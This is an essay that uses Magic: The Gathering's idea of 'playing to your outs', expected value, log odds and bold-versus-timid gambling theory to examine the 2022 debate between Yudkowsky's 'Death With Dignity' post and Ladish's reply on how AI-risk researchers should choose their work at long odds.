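# Playing to your outs and expected-value reasoning at long odds of catastrophe

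## What an out is, and how the dispute began

In card games, an out is a card that a losing player needs to draw to win. More broadly, an out is an uncertain event that would make a losing position winnable, such as an opponent's blunder or, outside games, a discovery that nobody has made yet. Playing to your outs means choosing the action that leaves you best placed if an identified out comes up, even if that action otherwise looks worse.

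The phrase "playing to your outs" is common among players of poker and of Magic: The Gathering, a trading-card game for two opponents who build their own decks. In April 2022 it entered an argument about whether humanity can survive the development of advanced artificial intelligence, and how people who think the odds are very poor should choose their work. Some people liked it at once, while others answered that a person who cannot list all their outs does better by making generally sound moves.

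### The game between Jones and Ruel

Reid Duke, a professional Magic player, uses one famous game to explain the idea in an article for Wizards of the Coast, Magic's publisher. In Magic, each player has life points, and whoever reaches zero loses. Creatures on the table can attack turn after turn, while a burn spell deals damage once, to a creature or to the opposing player.

Craig Jones was playing an aggressive deck with burn spells and falling further behind Olivier Ruel every turn when he drew one of those spells, Char. One commentator wanted him to kill Ruel's best creature with it, and the other argued for aiming it at Ruel. Jones aimed it at Ruel, leaving him on 3 life, and then drew Lightning Helix, which dealt the last 3 points.

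Duke judges that Jones was too far behind for killing the creature to save him. It would have removed a source of damage and made the table less lopsided, but Jones would have lasted only a few more turns. Ruel would also have kept the life points that Char took from him, so the Helix could not have finished him off. Drawing the Helix is no evidence that Jones chose well. Aiming Char at Ruel was right if it gave Jones a better chance of winning than killing the creature did, whether or not he then drew the card. The argument for his choice therefore depends on Duke's judgement that the ordinary move would have lost the game.

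Duke generalizes the argument with another card, End Hostilities, which destroys all creatures in play. Suppose a player will lose unless they draw it next turn. If they don't draw it, they lose whether they made ordinary moves or acted as though the card were certain to come, for example by holding one creature back in hand and sacrificing another to block an attack. The choice matters only if they draw the card. A player who made ordinary moves then has few life points left and will probably still lose, whereas a player who prepared has more life and a spare creature, and will probably win. Duke concludes that the player loses nothing by preparing, whether the deck holds four copies of the card or one.

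That conclusion holds only if the player is certain to lose whenever the card doesn't come. If ordinary moves would have won even a few of those games, preparing for End Hostilities means giving up some chance of winning them.

Duke notes that in real games a player often has more than one out and must estimate the odds of each, then look for a play that works for all of them. An out can also be a decision by the opponent. Duke's example is a player who is behind but holds Trumpet Blast, a spell that strengthens attackers. Waiting would delay the loss by only a turn. Attacking loses at once if the opponent blocks well, but a bad block keeps the player in the game.

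When the position is too tangled for the player to list the outs, Duke instead advises complicating the game. A player with two creatures against four has more chances than one with none against two, because the opponent may attack too eagerly or defend too timidly and leave an opening that nobody could have named in advance. So a losing player should be slower to trade creatures off, and may accept some extra damage to keep them on the table. This is close to generic play, which means choosing actions that improve the position across many possible situations, without betting on a particular out. It differs from routine good play because Duke gives nearly the opposite advice to a player who is ahead, which is to trade often and keep the game simple.

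Some positions have no outs in the deck. Star City Games' *Winning Games You've Lost* describes one in which the opponent has 8 life and attacks for 5, the player has 10 life, and the player's best possible draws are Lava Spikes, which deal 3 damage each. The player needs three Spikes but will be dead in two turns. The article's advice is to concede. Duke says never to concede before reaching zero life, except to save time or to hide information from a future opponent, because opponents miscount and players overlook cards. Both pieces of advice can follow from the same cards and arithmetic, but they differ on whether an opponent's mistake counts as an out. Much of the later dispute about AI involves a similar disagreement.

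### Probability, expected value and log odds

A player who knows which cards remain in the deck can easily calculate the probability of drawing an out. If 40 cards remain and 2 of them would win the game, the probability of drawing one next turn is 2/40, or 5%.

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 5% chance of paying $100 and a 95% chance of paying nothing has an expected value of 0.05 × $100 + 0.95 × $0 = $5.

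A game of Magic has only two payoffs, one for winning and one for losing, so losing narrowly earns no more than losing badly. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, a player with a 5% chance of winning has an expected value of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05, which is the probability of winning. Maximising expected value is therefore the same as maximising the probability of winning, and playing to outs in Jones's game is consistent with both. Killing the creature would have improved his position on the table, but a better position has no value unless it makes a win more likely. A failing company is different if it can still choose between paying its creditors half of what it owes and paying them nothing, because its losing outcomes differ in value.

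The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio, measured in bits when the base is 2. A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99, or about −6.6 bits, and a 2% chance is about −5.6 bits, so doubling a small probability adds almost exactly one bit. Adding one bit to a 1% chance therefore raises it by about one percentage point, while adding one bit to an even chance, which is 0 bits, raises it by nearly seventeen points, to two thirds. Plotted against log odds, probability follows the S-shaped logistic curve, which is almost flat at both ends and steep between them.

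### The exchange of April 2022

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. On 1 April 2022 he published a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, announcing "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. He thought humanity was very unlikely to survive advanced AI, because alignment was extremely hard, nobody had a plan that could plausibly work, and he expected companies to continue despite any warnings researchers managed to give them.

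Yudkowsky thought that odds this long made it hard to stay motivated. Doubling a minute chance of survival still leaves it at 0% when rounded to a whole percentage point, and few people can work for years toward a change that small. So he proposed measuring progress in log odds. A project that doubles the chance adds one bit to humanity's log odds, which he called a bit of "dignity". A person can aim for that bit and get it without believing that humanity will survive. Whether log odds are a sound goal or only a good way to keep up morale is a separate dispute.

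Much of the post defends staying honest at bad odds. Yudkowsky rejected the argument that one may as well act as though a clever scheme will work, since everyone is dead otherwise. He thought people who reason this way pile up comfortable improbabilities, which are unlikely assumptions adopted because the situation looks hopeless without them. If humanity did survive, he expected it to be because of a surprise. His picture of the problem would turn out to be wrong in some helpful way, and people who had kept working within that bleak picture could use the opening. This possibility is called model error, meaning that the planner's picture of the situation, including the judgement that it is nearly lost, is wrong. Yudkowsky placed what hope he had in such a surprise, though he warned that surprises make hard problems harder more often than they make them easier.

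*Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity* collects excerpts from the discussions that MIRI published from November 2021. The excerpts make it hard to dismiss the post as a joke, as some readers did because of its date. In one of the November exchanges, Yudkowsky said that he could see no way out through hard work alone, but that one could hope for a miracle that broke some part of his model. Preparing for an unknown miracle, he said, probably looked like trying to die with more dignity on the mainline (his word for the course of events he thought most likely). People who managed that would be better placed if the miracle came, so on this account dignity is a way of preparing for outs that nobody can name.

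A short restatement, *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, makes the psychological case more bluntly. It argues that people who care about survival but see no decent chance of it often do nothing, when they should do whatever has the best chance. They lie in bed depressed or spend a tech salary on short-term pleasures. Ideally they would change their psychology, but people have a poor record of doing so.

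Jeffrey Ladish answered within days in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. For the sake of argument, he accepted Yudkowsky's estimate and the aim of raising the log odds, but he disliked the name and the mood that came with it. His alternative grew out of a conversation with Eli Rose and Seraphina Nix. Rose pointed to the advice Magic players give each other, which is that a player who is far enough behind should look for draws that could still win and plan for one of them, because limiting the damage and collecting small gains will nearly always lose.

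Ladish believed that this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's under a better name. The two are compatible even though Yudkowsky wanted people to collect small gains, because he measured those gains in bits of log odds, which track the chance of success itself. Killing Ruel's creature would have improved Jones's position on the table but, if Duke is right, added nothing to his chance of winning. Ladish could therefore reject gains of that kind and still accept Yudkowsky's.

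Ladish's argument from motivation is mostly about the connotations of "dying with dignity." When he searched for the phrase, he found that it ordinarily refers to terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. It suggests acceptance, and he pictured someone peaceful who had stopped fighting. A Magic player at long odds, by contrast, knows that most continuations lose but keeps looking for one that wins. Ladish thought people could keep hoping without inflating the probabilities, and that hope motivated him.

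This is thin evidence, and Ladish was open about that. He wrote in the comments on the post that he was very confident the dignity framing was counterproductive for him and somewhat confident that outs would help people like him, but not very confident that outs were the better framing in general. He also mentioned a leading alignment researcher who said that hearing Yudkowsky say every plan would fail had hurt their motivation. These are only two cases, and neither shows whether a better mood leads to better work.

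Ladish also set limits to his advice, which are easy to miss when the phrase is repeated without the post. He warned against planning as if one clever scheme would work, because the world is more complicated than a Magic deck and a planner can't just wait for a particular card. He expected that playing to outs might mean spending most of one's time looking for them, such as by searching for alignment strategies that might work, finding exceptionally able researchers, or working out policies that would buy time and calm the race between developers. He thought someone with no outs should start searching rather than settle for the nearest available plan and pretend it will work. He also did not mean the phrase to justify violent or reckless plans, most of which he considered stupid and unlikely to succeed anyway.

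He did think one kind of long shot was legitimate. Any successful plan would probably need several things to go right, and a person could work on one of them even if the others looked unlikely to arrive in time. Arithmetic supports this, at least in a simple case. If a plan needs three independent successes with a 10% chance each, its overall chance is 0.1%. Raising one of the three to 20% doubles that to 0.2%, a gain of one bit, and the person who does this doesn't have to believe that the other two will happen.

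### Who the two framings suit

Readers of *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* disagreed about whom each phrase would help. One reader suggested that "die with dignity" should come first and "play to your outs" later. This reader thought that if Yudkowsky had announced "Play To Your Outs" instead, he would have failed to make people face how bad things were, leaving them more tempted to deceive themselves or break ethical rules. But the reader also thought that many people who had absorbed the grim message would do better work if they thought about outs from day to day. The reader had needed a period of mourning, which came to a head in October 2017, but did not think mourning was the right mood for getting through a task list.

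Another reader preferred dignity throughout, mainly because of its timing. If survival depends on an unexpected opening that comes late, the reader argued, the people able to use it should not be facing the danger emotionally for the first time. They might be steadier if they had come to terms with probable death early, while advanced AI was still easy to ignore. The reader admitted to knowing almost nothing about psychology, and nobody in the exchange cited any research on this.

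A third reply is less about mood, and when I picture a game of Magic, I think it is the hardest for Ladish to answer.

This reader argued that people cannot see the difference between two plans that both leave the chance of survival near zero, but can often tell which is more dignified, meaning which one sane people who cared about the outcome would choose. The reader granted that if humanity had outs and knew how to play to them, planning around them would make sense, as it does for a Magic player hoping to draw a Fireball. But the reader thought the plans that looked most promising at the time were more like tidying a codebase when nobody knows where the bugs are. The argument works only if a sense of dignity does track the chance of survival, which the reader called the crux.

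Another reader doubted that the phrase would work for a large group. One player with one deck can commit to an out, but a hundred people without shared leadership, each playing to a different out, might spend much of their effort working against each other. Ladish replied that too few people were trying to come up with good plans, which he considered a bigger problem than people coming up with dangerous ones.

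The critics' central objection was that people in the real world don't know their outs. A reader, Joe_Collman, contrasted them with Magic players, who do, and wrote that someone playing to the outs they can think of may wreck others they never noticed. Another reader added that if one of the outs is that the next few turns will go less badly than feared, then almost any way of playing to outs does worse than playing for "generic-looking EV" (expected value).

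Neither side disputed the aim of raising the chance of survival. Ladish said he and Yudkowsky had the same strategy, while Ladish's critics said his phrase would lead people to choose different actions. Both can be right if the phrase changes what people do only when they mistake a partial list of outs for a complete one. The question is whether playing to outs and generic play are two decision rules or one rule applied with different knowledge. If they are one rule, the right advice depends on how complete the list is and how reliable the judgement is that the game is nearly lost. If they are two, they should recommend different moves even to a planner who knows every path to a win and its probability.

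## Theory: when the paths to a win are known

If a contest can end only in a win or a loss, and a planner knows every path to a win and how likely each one is, then the action that plays best to the outs also has the highest expected value. Generic play is then one more action to compare, and in some positions it is the best one. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and much of the argument in 2022 was about whether its assumptions hold outside a card game.

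### Why hopeless situations drop out

To calculate an expected value, you need a number for each outcome, which decision theorists call its utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that utilities have no natural zero or unit, so doubling all of them, or adding ten to each, doesn't change how the options rank.

When the only outcomes are a win and a loss, scoring them as 1 and 0 loses no information, and how badly the player wants to win doesn't affect which move is best. If there were a third outcome between them, the player would have to decide how much it is worth relative to a win and a loss.

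Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, prove more generally that anyone who obeys the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms can be described as maximising the chance of reaching a target, as long as the target may itself be uncertain. The axioms are standard conditions for consistent choice under uncertainty. The utility of an outcome is then the probability that it meets the target. A game is the simplest case, because the player knows that the target is a win.

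The next step is to split the probability of winning by situation. A situation, written s, is a full description of whatever the player doesn't know and can't control, such as the order of the cards left in the deck. For an action a,

P(win given a) = Σ P(s) × P(win given a and s),

where the sign Σ means adding up over all the situations. Bordley and LiCalzi use the same decomposition for an investor who doesn't know what inflation will be. The investor estimates the chance that a portfolio meets its target under high inflation and under low inflation, weights each by how likely that level of inflation is, and adds the two.

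To compare action a with another action b, subtract one sum from the other:

P(win given a) − P(win given b) = Σ P(s) × [P(win given a and s) − P(win given b and s)].

If both actions lose in some situation, the bracket for that situation is zero, so the situation adds nothing to the difference, however probable it is. If every available action loses there, the player can ignore the situation when comparing any of them.

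Suppose a deck can be in 100 equally likely orders and the player loses in 90 of them whatever they do. Of the other ten, action a wins in six and action b wins in three, so their chances of winning are 6% and 3%. Now suppose there were 990 hopeless orders instead of 90. The chances fall to 0.6% and 0.3%, but a still wins twice as often as b. The player only has to ask which action wins in more of the ten winnable orders, and this is what playing to your outs means.

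The bracket is also zero where both actions win, or where both have the same 30% chance. Savage introduced a general principle for such cases with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Republican would, so he should buy without knowing. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) traces how Savage turned this into a formal postulate, P2. Under P2, if two acts lead to the same results whenever some event fails to happen, the choice between them must not depend on what those shared results are.

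P2 is controversial, and Baccelli and Hartmann note that most rivals to expected-utility theory relax it. But a win-or-lose game with known probabilities avoids most of that dispute, because the subtraction above is only arithmetic. The player only has to prefer a higher chance of winning to a lower one.

The formula relies on the assumption that the action doesn't change which situation the player is in. A shuffled deck satisfies this, since holding back a creature doesn't move the cards. An opponent's reply also satisfies it if the situation is defined by what the opponent would do if attacked. In Duke's Trumpet Blast example, the opponent can block badly only if the player attacks, but whether the opponent would block badly is already fixed before the player chooses.

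### Duke's four cases

In his article for Wizards of the Coast, Duke sets out the End Hostilities example as four cases, which fit in a small table.

| | The card doesn't come | The card comes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | Loses | Probably loses |
| Preparing for the card | Loses | Probably wins |

Preparing does as well as ordinary play in the first column and better in the second. Decision theorists call this dominance. An action that is never worse than the alternative, and is better in some possible case, is the one to choose. The argument assumes nothing about the probability of drawing the card except that it isn't zero, so it works for one copy in the deck as well as for four.

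A prepared player who draws End Hostilities gets a better position but may still lose, so learning the case settles only part of the uncertainty. Baccelli and Hartmann distinguish this kind of dominance from the kind where learning the case settles all the uncertainty, and they prove that the partial kind is equivalent to P2. Duke's four cases and the rule about dropping shared results are therefore two forms of the same principle.

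The first column is based on Duke's premise that playing for the card sacrifices nothing. To see how much that premise matters, suppose that when the card comes, a prepared player wins 70% of the time and an unprepared one 30%, and that when it doesn't, the prepared player always loses while ordinary play wins a small share of games. With two copies among 40 cards, the card comes 5% of the time, so preparing gains 0.05 × 40 = 2 percentage points but gives up 95% of that small share. The gain and loss are equal when ordinary play wins about 2.1% of the games in which the card doesn't come.

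The balance point is about 4.4% with four copies and about 1% with one, so the number of copies matters once preparing has any downside. To justify preparing for a rarer out, the player has to be surer that ordinary play is hopeless without it. A player who is 98% sure has good reason to prepare for a card with four copies, but not for a card with one.

Duke applies the same reasoning in reverse to a player who is well ahead. That player wins anyway if the opponent doesn't draw End Hostilities, so they may as well assume the opponent will draw it and keep some creatures in hand to rebuild with afterwards. The premise that they win anyway needs the same check, because holding creatures back slows the attack. If the delay gives the opponent several extra turns, holding back makes the opponent more likely to find the card.

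### Two outs at once

Suppose a player has two outs, A and B. A comes up 10% of the time and B 5%, they never come up together, and the player loses the other 85% of games whatever they do. The player can prepare for A, prepare for B, or play normally, with these chances of winning:

| | If A comes (10%) | If B comes (5%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for A | 70% | 20% | 7% + 1% = 8% |
| Prepare for B | 20% | 80% | 2% + 4% = 6% |
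| Play normally | 30% | 30% | 3% + 1.5% = 4.5% |

Preparing for A is best. The highest figure in the table is the 80% for a player who prepares for B and sees B come, but B comes half as often as A, so that 80% adds only 4 points. Preparing for B would be better if B's probability rose above about 8.3% and nothing else changed.

If both outs were half as likely, the three totals would fall to 4%, 3% and 2.25%, and the moves would keep the same ranking. A player can therefore badly misjudge how desperate the position is and still choose correctly, as long as the remaining games really are lost and A is still twice as likely as B. A mistake about the ratio between the outs is more dangerous because it can change which move is best.

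Generic play loses this comparison because it wins only 30% of the games in which either out comes, and it would have to win more than about 53% of them to beat preparing for A. It would do so in some positions. If preparing for a particular card adds little, for instance because any reasonable position can use that card, then sound general moves are the best way to play to both outs. The planner finds this out by filling in the win rates in generic play's row, and doesn't need to adopt a general policy on betting on outs beforehand.

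The best move may also be a compromise between the two preparations. Suppose a fourth option wins 60% of the time if A comes and 50% if B comes. Its total chance of winning is 6% + 2.5% = 8.5%, higher than any of the three options in the table, even though it isn't the best move for either out alone.

### Acting as if an out will come

Duke tells a losing player to play on the assumption that one of their outs will come up. The player uses this assumption to choose a move and doesn't have to believe it. In the two-out example, one of the outs comes up in 15% of games. In those games, preparing for A wins about 53% of the time, preparing for B 40%, and normal play 30%. These are the earlier totals divided by 0.15, so the ranking is the same.

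Pretending is safe only for comparing moves within the game, and the player needs the original figure for any other purpose. Someone who has prepared for A still has an 8% chance of winning, so they should turn down an even-money bet that they will win. They should also use the 8% when deciding whether to play on or to concede and rest before the next match.

Assuming that A or B will come leads to the right choice, but assuming that one particular out will come is less safe. A player who assumes A will come compares the 70% from preparing for A with the 60% from the compromise move, and rejects the compromise. This lowers their overall chance of winning by half a percentage point, because the player has ignored the games in which B comes, half of which the compromise would win.

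In general, an assumption does no harm to the choice of a move if every available move would lose were the assumption false. Ladish drew a similar distinction in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, between comfortable improbabilities and things that have to work if humanity is to avoid extinction. If no plan can succeed without some discovery, people lose nothing by choosing their actions for the case in which the discovery arrives. Assuming a comfortable improbability can do harm, because the planner adopts it to keep the plans they like, when some other plan might have worked without it.

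The test covers every move the planner could make, including the ones they haven't thought of. A good player can check them all in a card game with a few creatures on the table, but in other situations the claim that no other move would work is usually the weakest part of the argument.

Even when an assumption is legitimate, the planner should keep track of its probability. A plan that needs three independent successes, each with a 10% chance, works only one time in a thousand, and the planner should consider that figure when deciding how much money or time to take from everything else they care about.

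### Bold and timid play

In the examples so far, the chance of an out coming up was fixed, and the player could only prepare for it. A gambler also chooses how much to risk at a time, which changes the chance of success. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out the theory in a 1965 book, and Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* gives a shorter account with proofs.

A gambler starts with some money and makes independent bets at even money, so a winning bet pays the amount staked. They stop when they reach a target or go broke, which makes the payoff win-or-lose. Under bold play, the gambler stakes everything on each bet, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Under timid play, they stake the minimum every time.

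If the chance of winning each bet is below 50%, no strategy is more likely to reach the target than bold play. If the chance is above 50% and there is a minimum stake, no strategy is more likely to reach it than timid play. At exactly 50%, the two strategies do equally well.

Siegrist proves both results with the same test. The first step is to calculate a strategy's chance of success from every possible fortune. The second is to check whether the gambler could ever raise that chance by making one different bet and then returning to the strategy. If not, no other strategy beats it, however complicated.

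Take a gambler with 8 units who needs 16. Bold play is a single bet of all 8, so its chance of success is the chance of winning one bet. For one-unit bets, write p for the chance of winning a bet and q for the chance of losing it. The chance of getting from x units to a units is then

((q/p)ˣ − 1) / ((q/p)ᵃ − 1).

If the chance of winning each bet is 45%, q/p is about 1.222. Its eighth power is about 4.98 and its sixteenth about 24.8, so the chance of getting from 8 units to 16 by staking 1 at a time is 3.98/23.8, or about 17%. Siegrist also shows that staking 2 units at a time to get from 8 to 16 is equivalent to staking 1 at a time to get from 4 to 8, so the same formula covers the stakes in between.

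| Stake per bet | Average number of bets | Success at a 45% win chance | Success at a 55% win chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 53 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| 2 units | 15 | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| 4 units | 4 | 40.1% | 59.9% |
| 8 units | 1 | 45% | 55% |

A gambler trying to reach a target should bet large when the chance of winning each bet is below 50% and small when it is above. Five points either way are enough to reverse the advice. At 45%, a gambler who makes one-unit bets out of caution cuts their chance of reaching the target by more than half.

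The reason is the total amount staked. At a 45% win chance, the gambler loses on average a tenth of every unit staked, because 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10. Betting one unit at a time takes about 53 bets on average, so the gambler loses about 5.3 units on average and is left with 2.7 of the original 8. Since the gambler finishes with either 16 units or nothing, the chance of finishing with 16 must be 2.7/16, or about 17%. The bold gambler stakes all 8 units once and loses 0.8 on average, so the chance of finishing with 16 is 7.2/16, or 45%.

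So in an unfavourable game, the best strategy is to stake as little as possible in total before the game ends. Repetition hurts the weaker side because each further bet loses money on average. Good and bad luck also tend to cancel over many bets, and the weaker side needs the good to outweigh the bad. With a 55% chance of winning each bet, each unit staked adds a tenth of a unit on average, so the gambler wants to stake as much as possible in total, in bets too small to ruin them early. Half-unit bets would raise the 83% to about 96%, and Siegrist shows that the chance of success approaches certainty as the bets shrink.

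Bold play limits the damage from bad odds but can't remove it. In LibreTexts' *Optimal Strategies*, a textbook version of the same material, Siegrist states that when the bets are unfair, no strategy's chance of success can exceed the starting fortune divided by the target. That limit is 50% here.

A gambler who is further behind has a lower maximum chance of success, but the choice of strategy makes a proportionally larger difference. With 2 units and a target of 16, the maximum is 12.5%. Bold play requires three wins in a row and succeeds about 9.1% of the time, while one-unit bets succeed about 2.1% of the time.

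Bold play isn't the only optimal strategy in an unfair game, and some of the others look much more cautious. Under bold play, a gambler with 10 units who needs 16 would stake 6. They could instead stake 2, which would take them to 12 or 8. If they continue correctly, their chance of success is exactly the same, about 56% when each bet has a 45% chance of winning. Siegrist shows that there are infinitely many such strategies. So a losing player doesn't always have to make the largest gamble at once, as long as the smaller one doesn't lead to more betting in total.

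Some positions in Magic resemble a casino game with unfavourable odds. Jones was falling further behind Ruel every turn, so a longer game would have favoured Ruel. But the theorem applies only to players who lose ground on average each time they play, and not everyone who is behind does. Suppose a player has two winning cards among 40 and can survive an extra turn without weakening their position. That player should stall, because one draw finds a winning card 5% of the time and two draws find one almost 10% of the time. The case for bold play applies to a losing player only if waiting hurts their chances more than the extra draws help.

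### Where bold play stops being best

The theorem holds under some changes to the game and fails under others. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2018) reviews several changes under which it holds. Dubins and Savage also proved that bold play is still best when a winning bet pays more or less than even money, provided the bet is unfair. A bet that pays nine to one is unfair if it wins less than 10% of the time, so the result covers long shots as well as near-even bets.

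One of them is a cap on stakes. If the gambler may never bet more than some fraction of the target, the natural version of bold play is to stake the smallest of the cap, all the money in hand, and the amount needed to reach the target. This is still best if the cap is exactly a third, a quarter, a fifth, and so on, of the target, but not for many caps in between.

Suppose the target is 100, the cap is 30, and the gambler has 49. The bold bet is 30. If it loses, the gambler has 19, and three wins in a row take them to 38, 68 and then 98, so they need a fourth win. A gambler who had staked 29 instead would have 20 after losing, and three wins would take them to 40, 70 and then 100.

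This matters a good deal when each bet is unlikely to win. At 10% a bet, three wins in a row happen once in a thousand tries, and four happen once in ten thousand. Staking one unit less gives the gambler a second, three-win path to the target. If the first bet wins, the smaller stake does no harm, because one more win is still enough.

Schweinsberg proved that if the cap is an irrational fraction of the target and the win chance is below 50%, there is some fortune from which the gambler should stake slightly less than the bold amount. The practical difference may be tiny, but the reasoning is similar to Duke's. The gambler looks ahead to the run of events that could still win, and gives up a little now so that the run will be long enough.

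Bold play may also not be the best strategy when the chance of winning a bet depends on the gambler's fortune. Schweinsberg credits Dubins with showing that this can happen even if every bet is unfavourable. As an extreme example, suppose that a gambler needs 16 units and wins 49% of bets at every fortune except 8, where they win only 10%. With 8 units, the bold bet of all 8 succeeds 10% of the time. If they stake one unit first and then play boldly, they will probably drop to 7 units, where the odds are much better, and their overall chance of reaching 16 is about 39%.

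Here the gambler does best to leave a bad position before taking the large risk, even if that means falling further behind. Many real competitors face a situation more like this one than like roulette. Better equipment or more members may improve a team's odds on its next attempt, and in that case the team does better to improve its general position before it gambles. The argument for betting everything immediately holds only if nothing the competitor can do first would improve the odds enough to justify the delay.

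The third limit is time, since timid play in a favourable game may take far longer than the gambler has. In *How to Gamble If You're in a Hurry*, Ekhad and Zeilberger (2014) distinguish between reaching a target eventually, reaching it by a deadline, and reaching it quickly at an acceptable risk. In their example, a gambler who wins 60% of bets has $100 and wants $200. Betting one dollar at a time succeeds almost surely but takes 500 rounds on average, while betting all $100 at once takes one round and succeeds 60% of the time.

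A middle course succeeds far more often than the bold bet and takes far fewer rounds than the timid one. If the gambler stakes about a tenth of their current money each time, a version of a rule named after the engineer John Kelly, they succeed about 99.99% of the time, in 45 rounds on average. A gambler who has time for 45 rounds but not 500 therefore gives up almost no chance of success by choosing this strategy over the timid one.

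For a fixed deadline, Ekhad and Zeilberger work backwards. With no rounds left, the gambler has either reached the target or failed. With one round left, each possible stake leads to a fortune whose chance is already known, and the gambler picks the stake with the best average. Repeating this gives the best stake for any fortune and any number of rounds. In symbols, if f(i, T) is the best chance with i units and T rounds left, then f(i, T) is the largest value, over all allowed stakes x, of

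p × f(i + x, T − 1) + (1 − p) × f(i − x, T − 1).

This is again a sum over situations, with one term for a win and one for a loss.

If the earlier gambler, with 8 units, a target of 16 and a 55% chance of winning each bet, can make only three bets, one-unit bets can't reach the target, so the strategy that succeeded 83% of the time now always fails. Staking all 8 units at once succeeds 55% of the time. The best first stake is 4. A win takes the gambler to 12, with two chances to win the remaining 4 units, and a loss leaves them with 4, so they need to win both remaining bets. Starting with a stake of 4 gives a total chance of about 57.5%.

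The gambler is still favoured on every bet, but the deadline has removed most of the benefit. Being favoured is a reason for patience only if there is time for many bets.

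## Theory: when the list of outs is incomplete or the diagnosis is wrong

Planners outside a card game rarely know every path to a win, and they may be wrong to think they are losing. Playing to outs and maximising expected value lead to the same choice when the outs are known, but either kind of ignorance can make generic play better. How much ignorance is needed for that depends mostly on what the planner gives up to prepare for a particular out.

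### Outs that nobody has listed

In the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Joe_Collman objected that people in the real world don't know their outs, and wanted Ladish's phrase to come with warnings that something that looks like an out may not be one and that the outs a person can think of may be a small share of those that exist. Playing to that small share feels the same as playing to all of them, so people get no signal that they are ruining the rest.

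His example was buying time. Some people would count a long delay in AI development as an out, and he found it easy to imagine bad plans for causing one, with very harmful side effects. Some of those plans would look rational to anyone who assumed there was no other way to avoid losing. People can make that assumption without stating or noticing it, just by forgetting to ask whether someone else has found, or will find, an approach they missed.

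In the earlier example with two outs, A came up in 10% of games and B in 5%, and the player lost the rest. Preparing for A won 8% of all games and normal play won 4.5%. Suppose some of the games the player wrote off contain a third out, C, which the player hasn't noticed. Normal play wins 60% of the games in which C comes up, while preparing for A wins none of them because it uses up a card that C needs.

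Normal play is then better if C comes up more than about 5.8% of the time. At that threshold, 20.8% of games contain an out, and the player's list covers 72% of those games (15 of the 20.8 percentage points). If the list covers a smaller share, the player would do better to ignore A and play normally.

The result depends on preparation for A ruining C. If the player could use C just as well after preparing for A as after playing normally, C would add the same amount to both totals, and the player could ignore it however likely it was. An incomplete list is therefore a reason not to play to outs only if committing to a known out also damages the unknown ones.

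One reader argued that plans that depend on an assumption are very likely to hurt the remaining opportunities if the assumption is false, and that the harm is worse when different people commit to different plans. According to this reader, Yudkowsky also believed that planners greatly overrate their chances even when their assumptions hold. He therefore preferred safety work that does no damage if its assumptions fail, and hoped that enough of it would be finished when an unexpected opening came. Another reader suggested keeping things simple by promoting alignment research, persuading friends and volunteering, and thought that anything questionable or too complicated was as likely to do harm as good.

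The reader who favoured "generic-looking EV" went further, arguing that people should play to their outs only when they are extremely sure what all of them are, which in practice means never. The reader reasoned that someone who has sacrificed a sound position to prepare for one card is badly placed to benefit if the next few turns do less damage than feared. Ladish had advised people without outs to look for some, and this reader replied that if the advice comes down to learning more about the game, people should drop the phrase "play to your outs".

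That standard is too strict. In the example with A, B and C, the player can miss a quarter of the outs and still do best by preparing for A, even though preparing for A makes C useless.

### Ladish's reply

Ladish agreed that finding outs is very hard, but he didn't think this counted against him. He wrote that someone without a map to victory will probably lose, and he expected that in most worlds where humanity survives, some people found outs and played to them. He also thought that only the first of Joe_Collman's warnings described the main problem. If Yudkowsky was right, humanity had essentially no outs, so people were mistaking hopeless plans for outs rather than neglecting good outs for worse ones.

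That answer to the warning about missing outs is weak. If there are no outs at all, no choice matters. But if there are outs that nobody has identified, a badly chosen plan could ruin them.

His claim about the winning worlds is more plausible, but it is about how winners behaved, and a planner needs to know how often each kind of behaviour wins. Suppose people commit to something they believe is an out in 1,000 possible worlds and win in 10 of them. In another 200 worlds, people do sound general work and win in 4. People played to an out in 10 of the 14 winning worlds, or 71%. General work still wins twice as often, in 2% of the worlds where people do it, compared with 1% for playing to an out.

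People who win by playing to an out may also have spent years on general preparation before they saw it. Ladish said he knew of no outs at the time, so he was working on things that outs might require, hoping that someone would find a good one and occasionally trying to find one himself. His critics could have recommended much the same. They would disagree with him once someone believed they had found an out and had to decide how much to give up for it.

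### How sure a planner must be of losing

Suppose a planner has a model of the situation in which almost everything fails, but assigns a 10% probability to the model being wrong. If the model is right, a plan built around one out wins 2% of the time and generic play wins 0.2%. If the model is wrong and the situation is much less desperate, the out-specific plan wins 30% of the time and generic play wins 50%, because the plan gave up advantages that turned out to be useful.

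| | Grim model right (90%) | Grim model wrong (10%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-specific plan | 2% | 30% | 1.8% + 3% = 4.8% |
| Generic play | 0.2% | 50% | 0.18% + 5% = 5.2% |

Generic play has the higher expected value, even though the out-specific plan is ten times as good in the situation the planner thinks is nine times as likely. Expected value depends on the difference in percentage points, and the out-specific plan gains 1.8 points if the grim model is right but loses 20 if it is wrong.

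Write m for the credence that the model is wrong. The two choices are equally good when

(1 − m) × 1.8 = m × 20,

which gives m = 1.8/21.8, or about 8.3%. So the planner needs to be about 92% sure of the grim model before the out-specific plan becomes the better choice.

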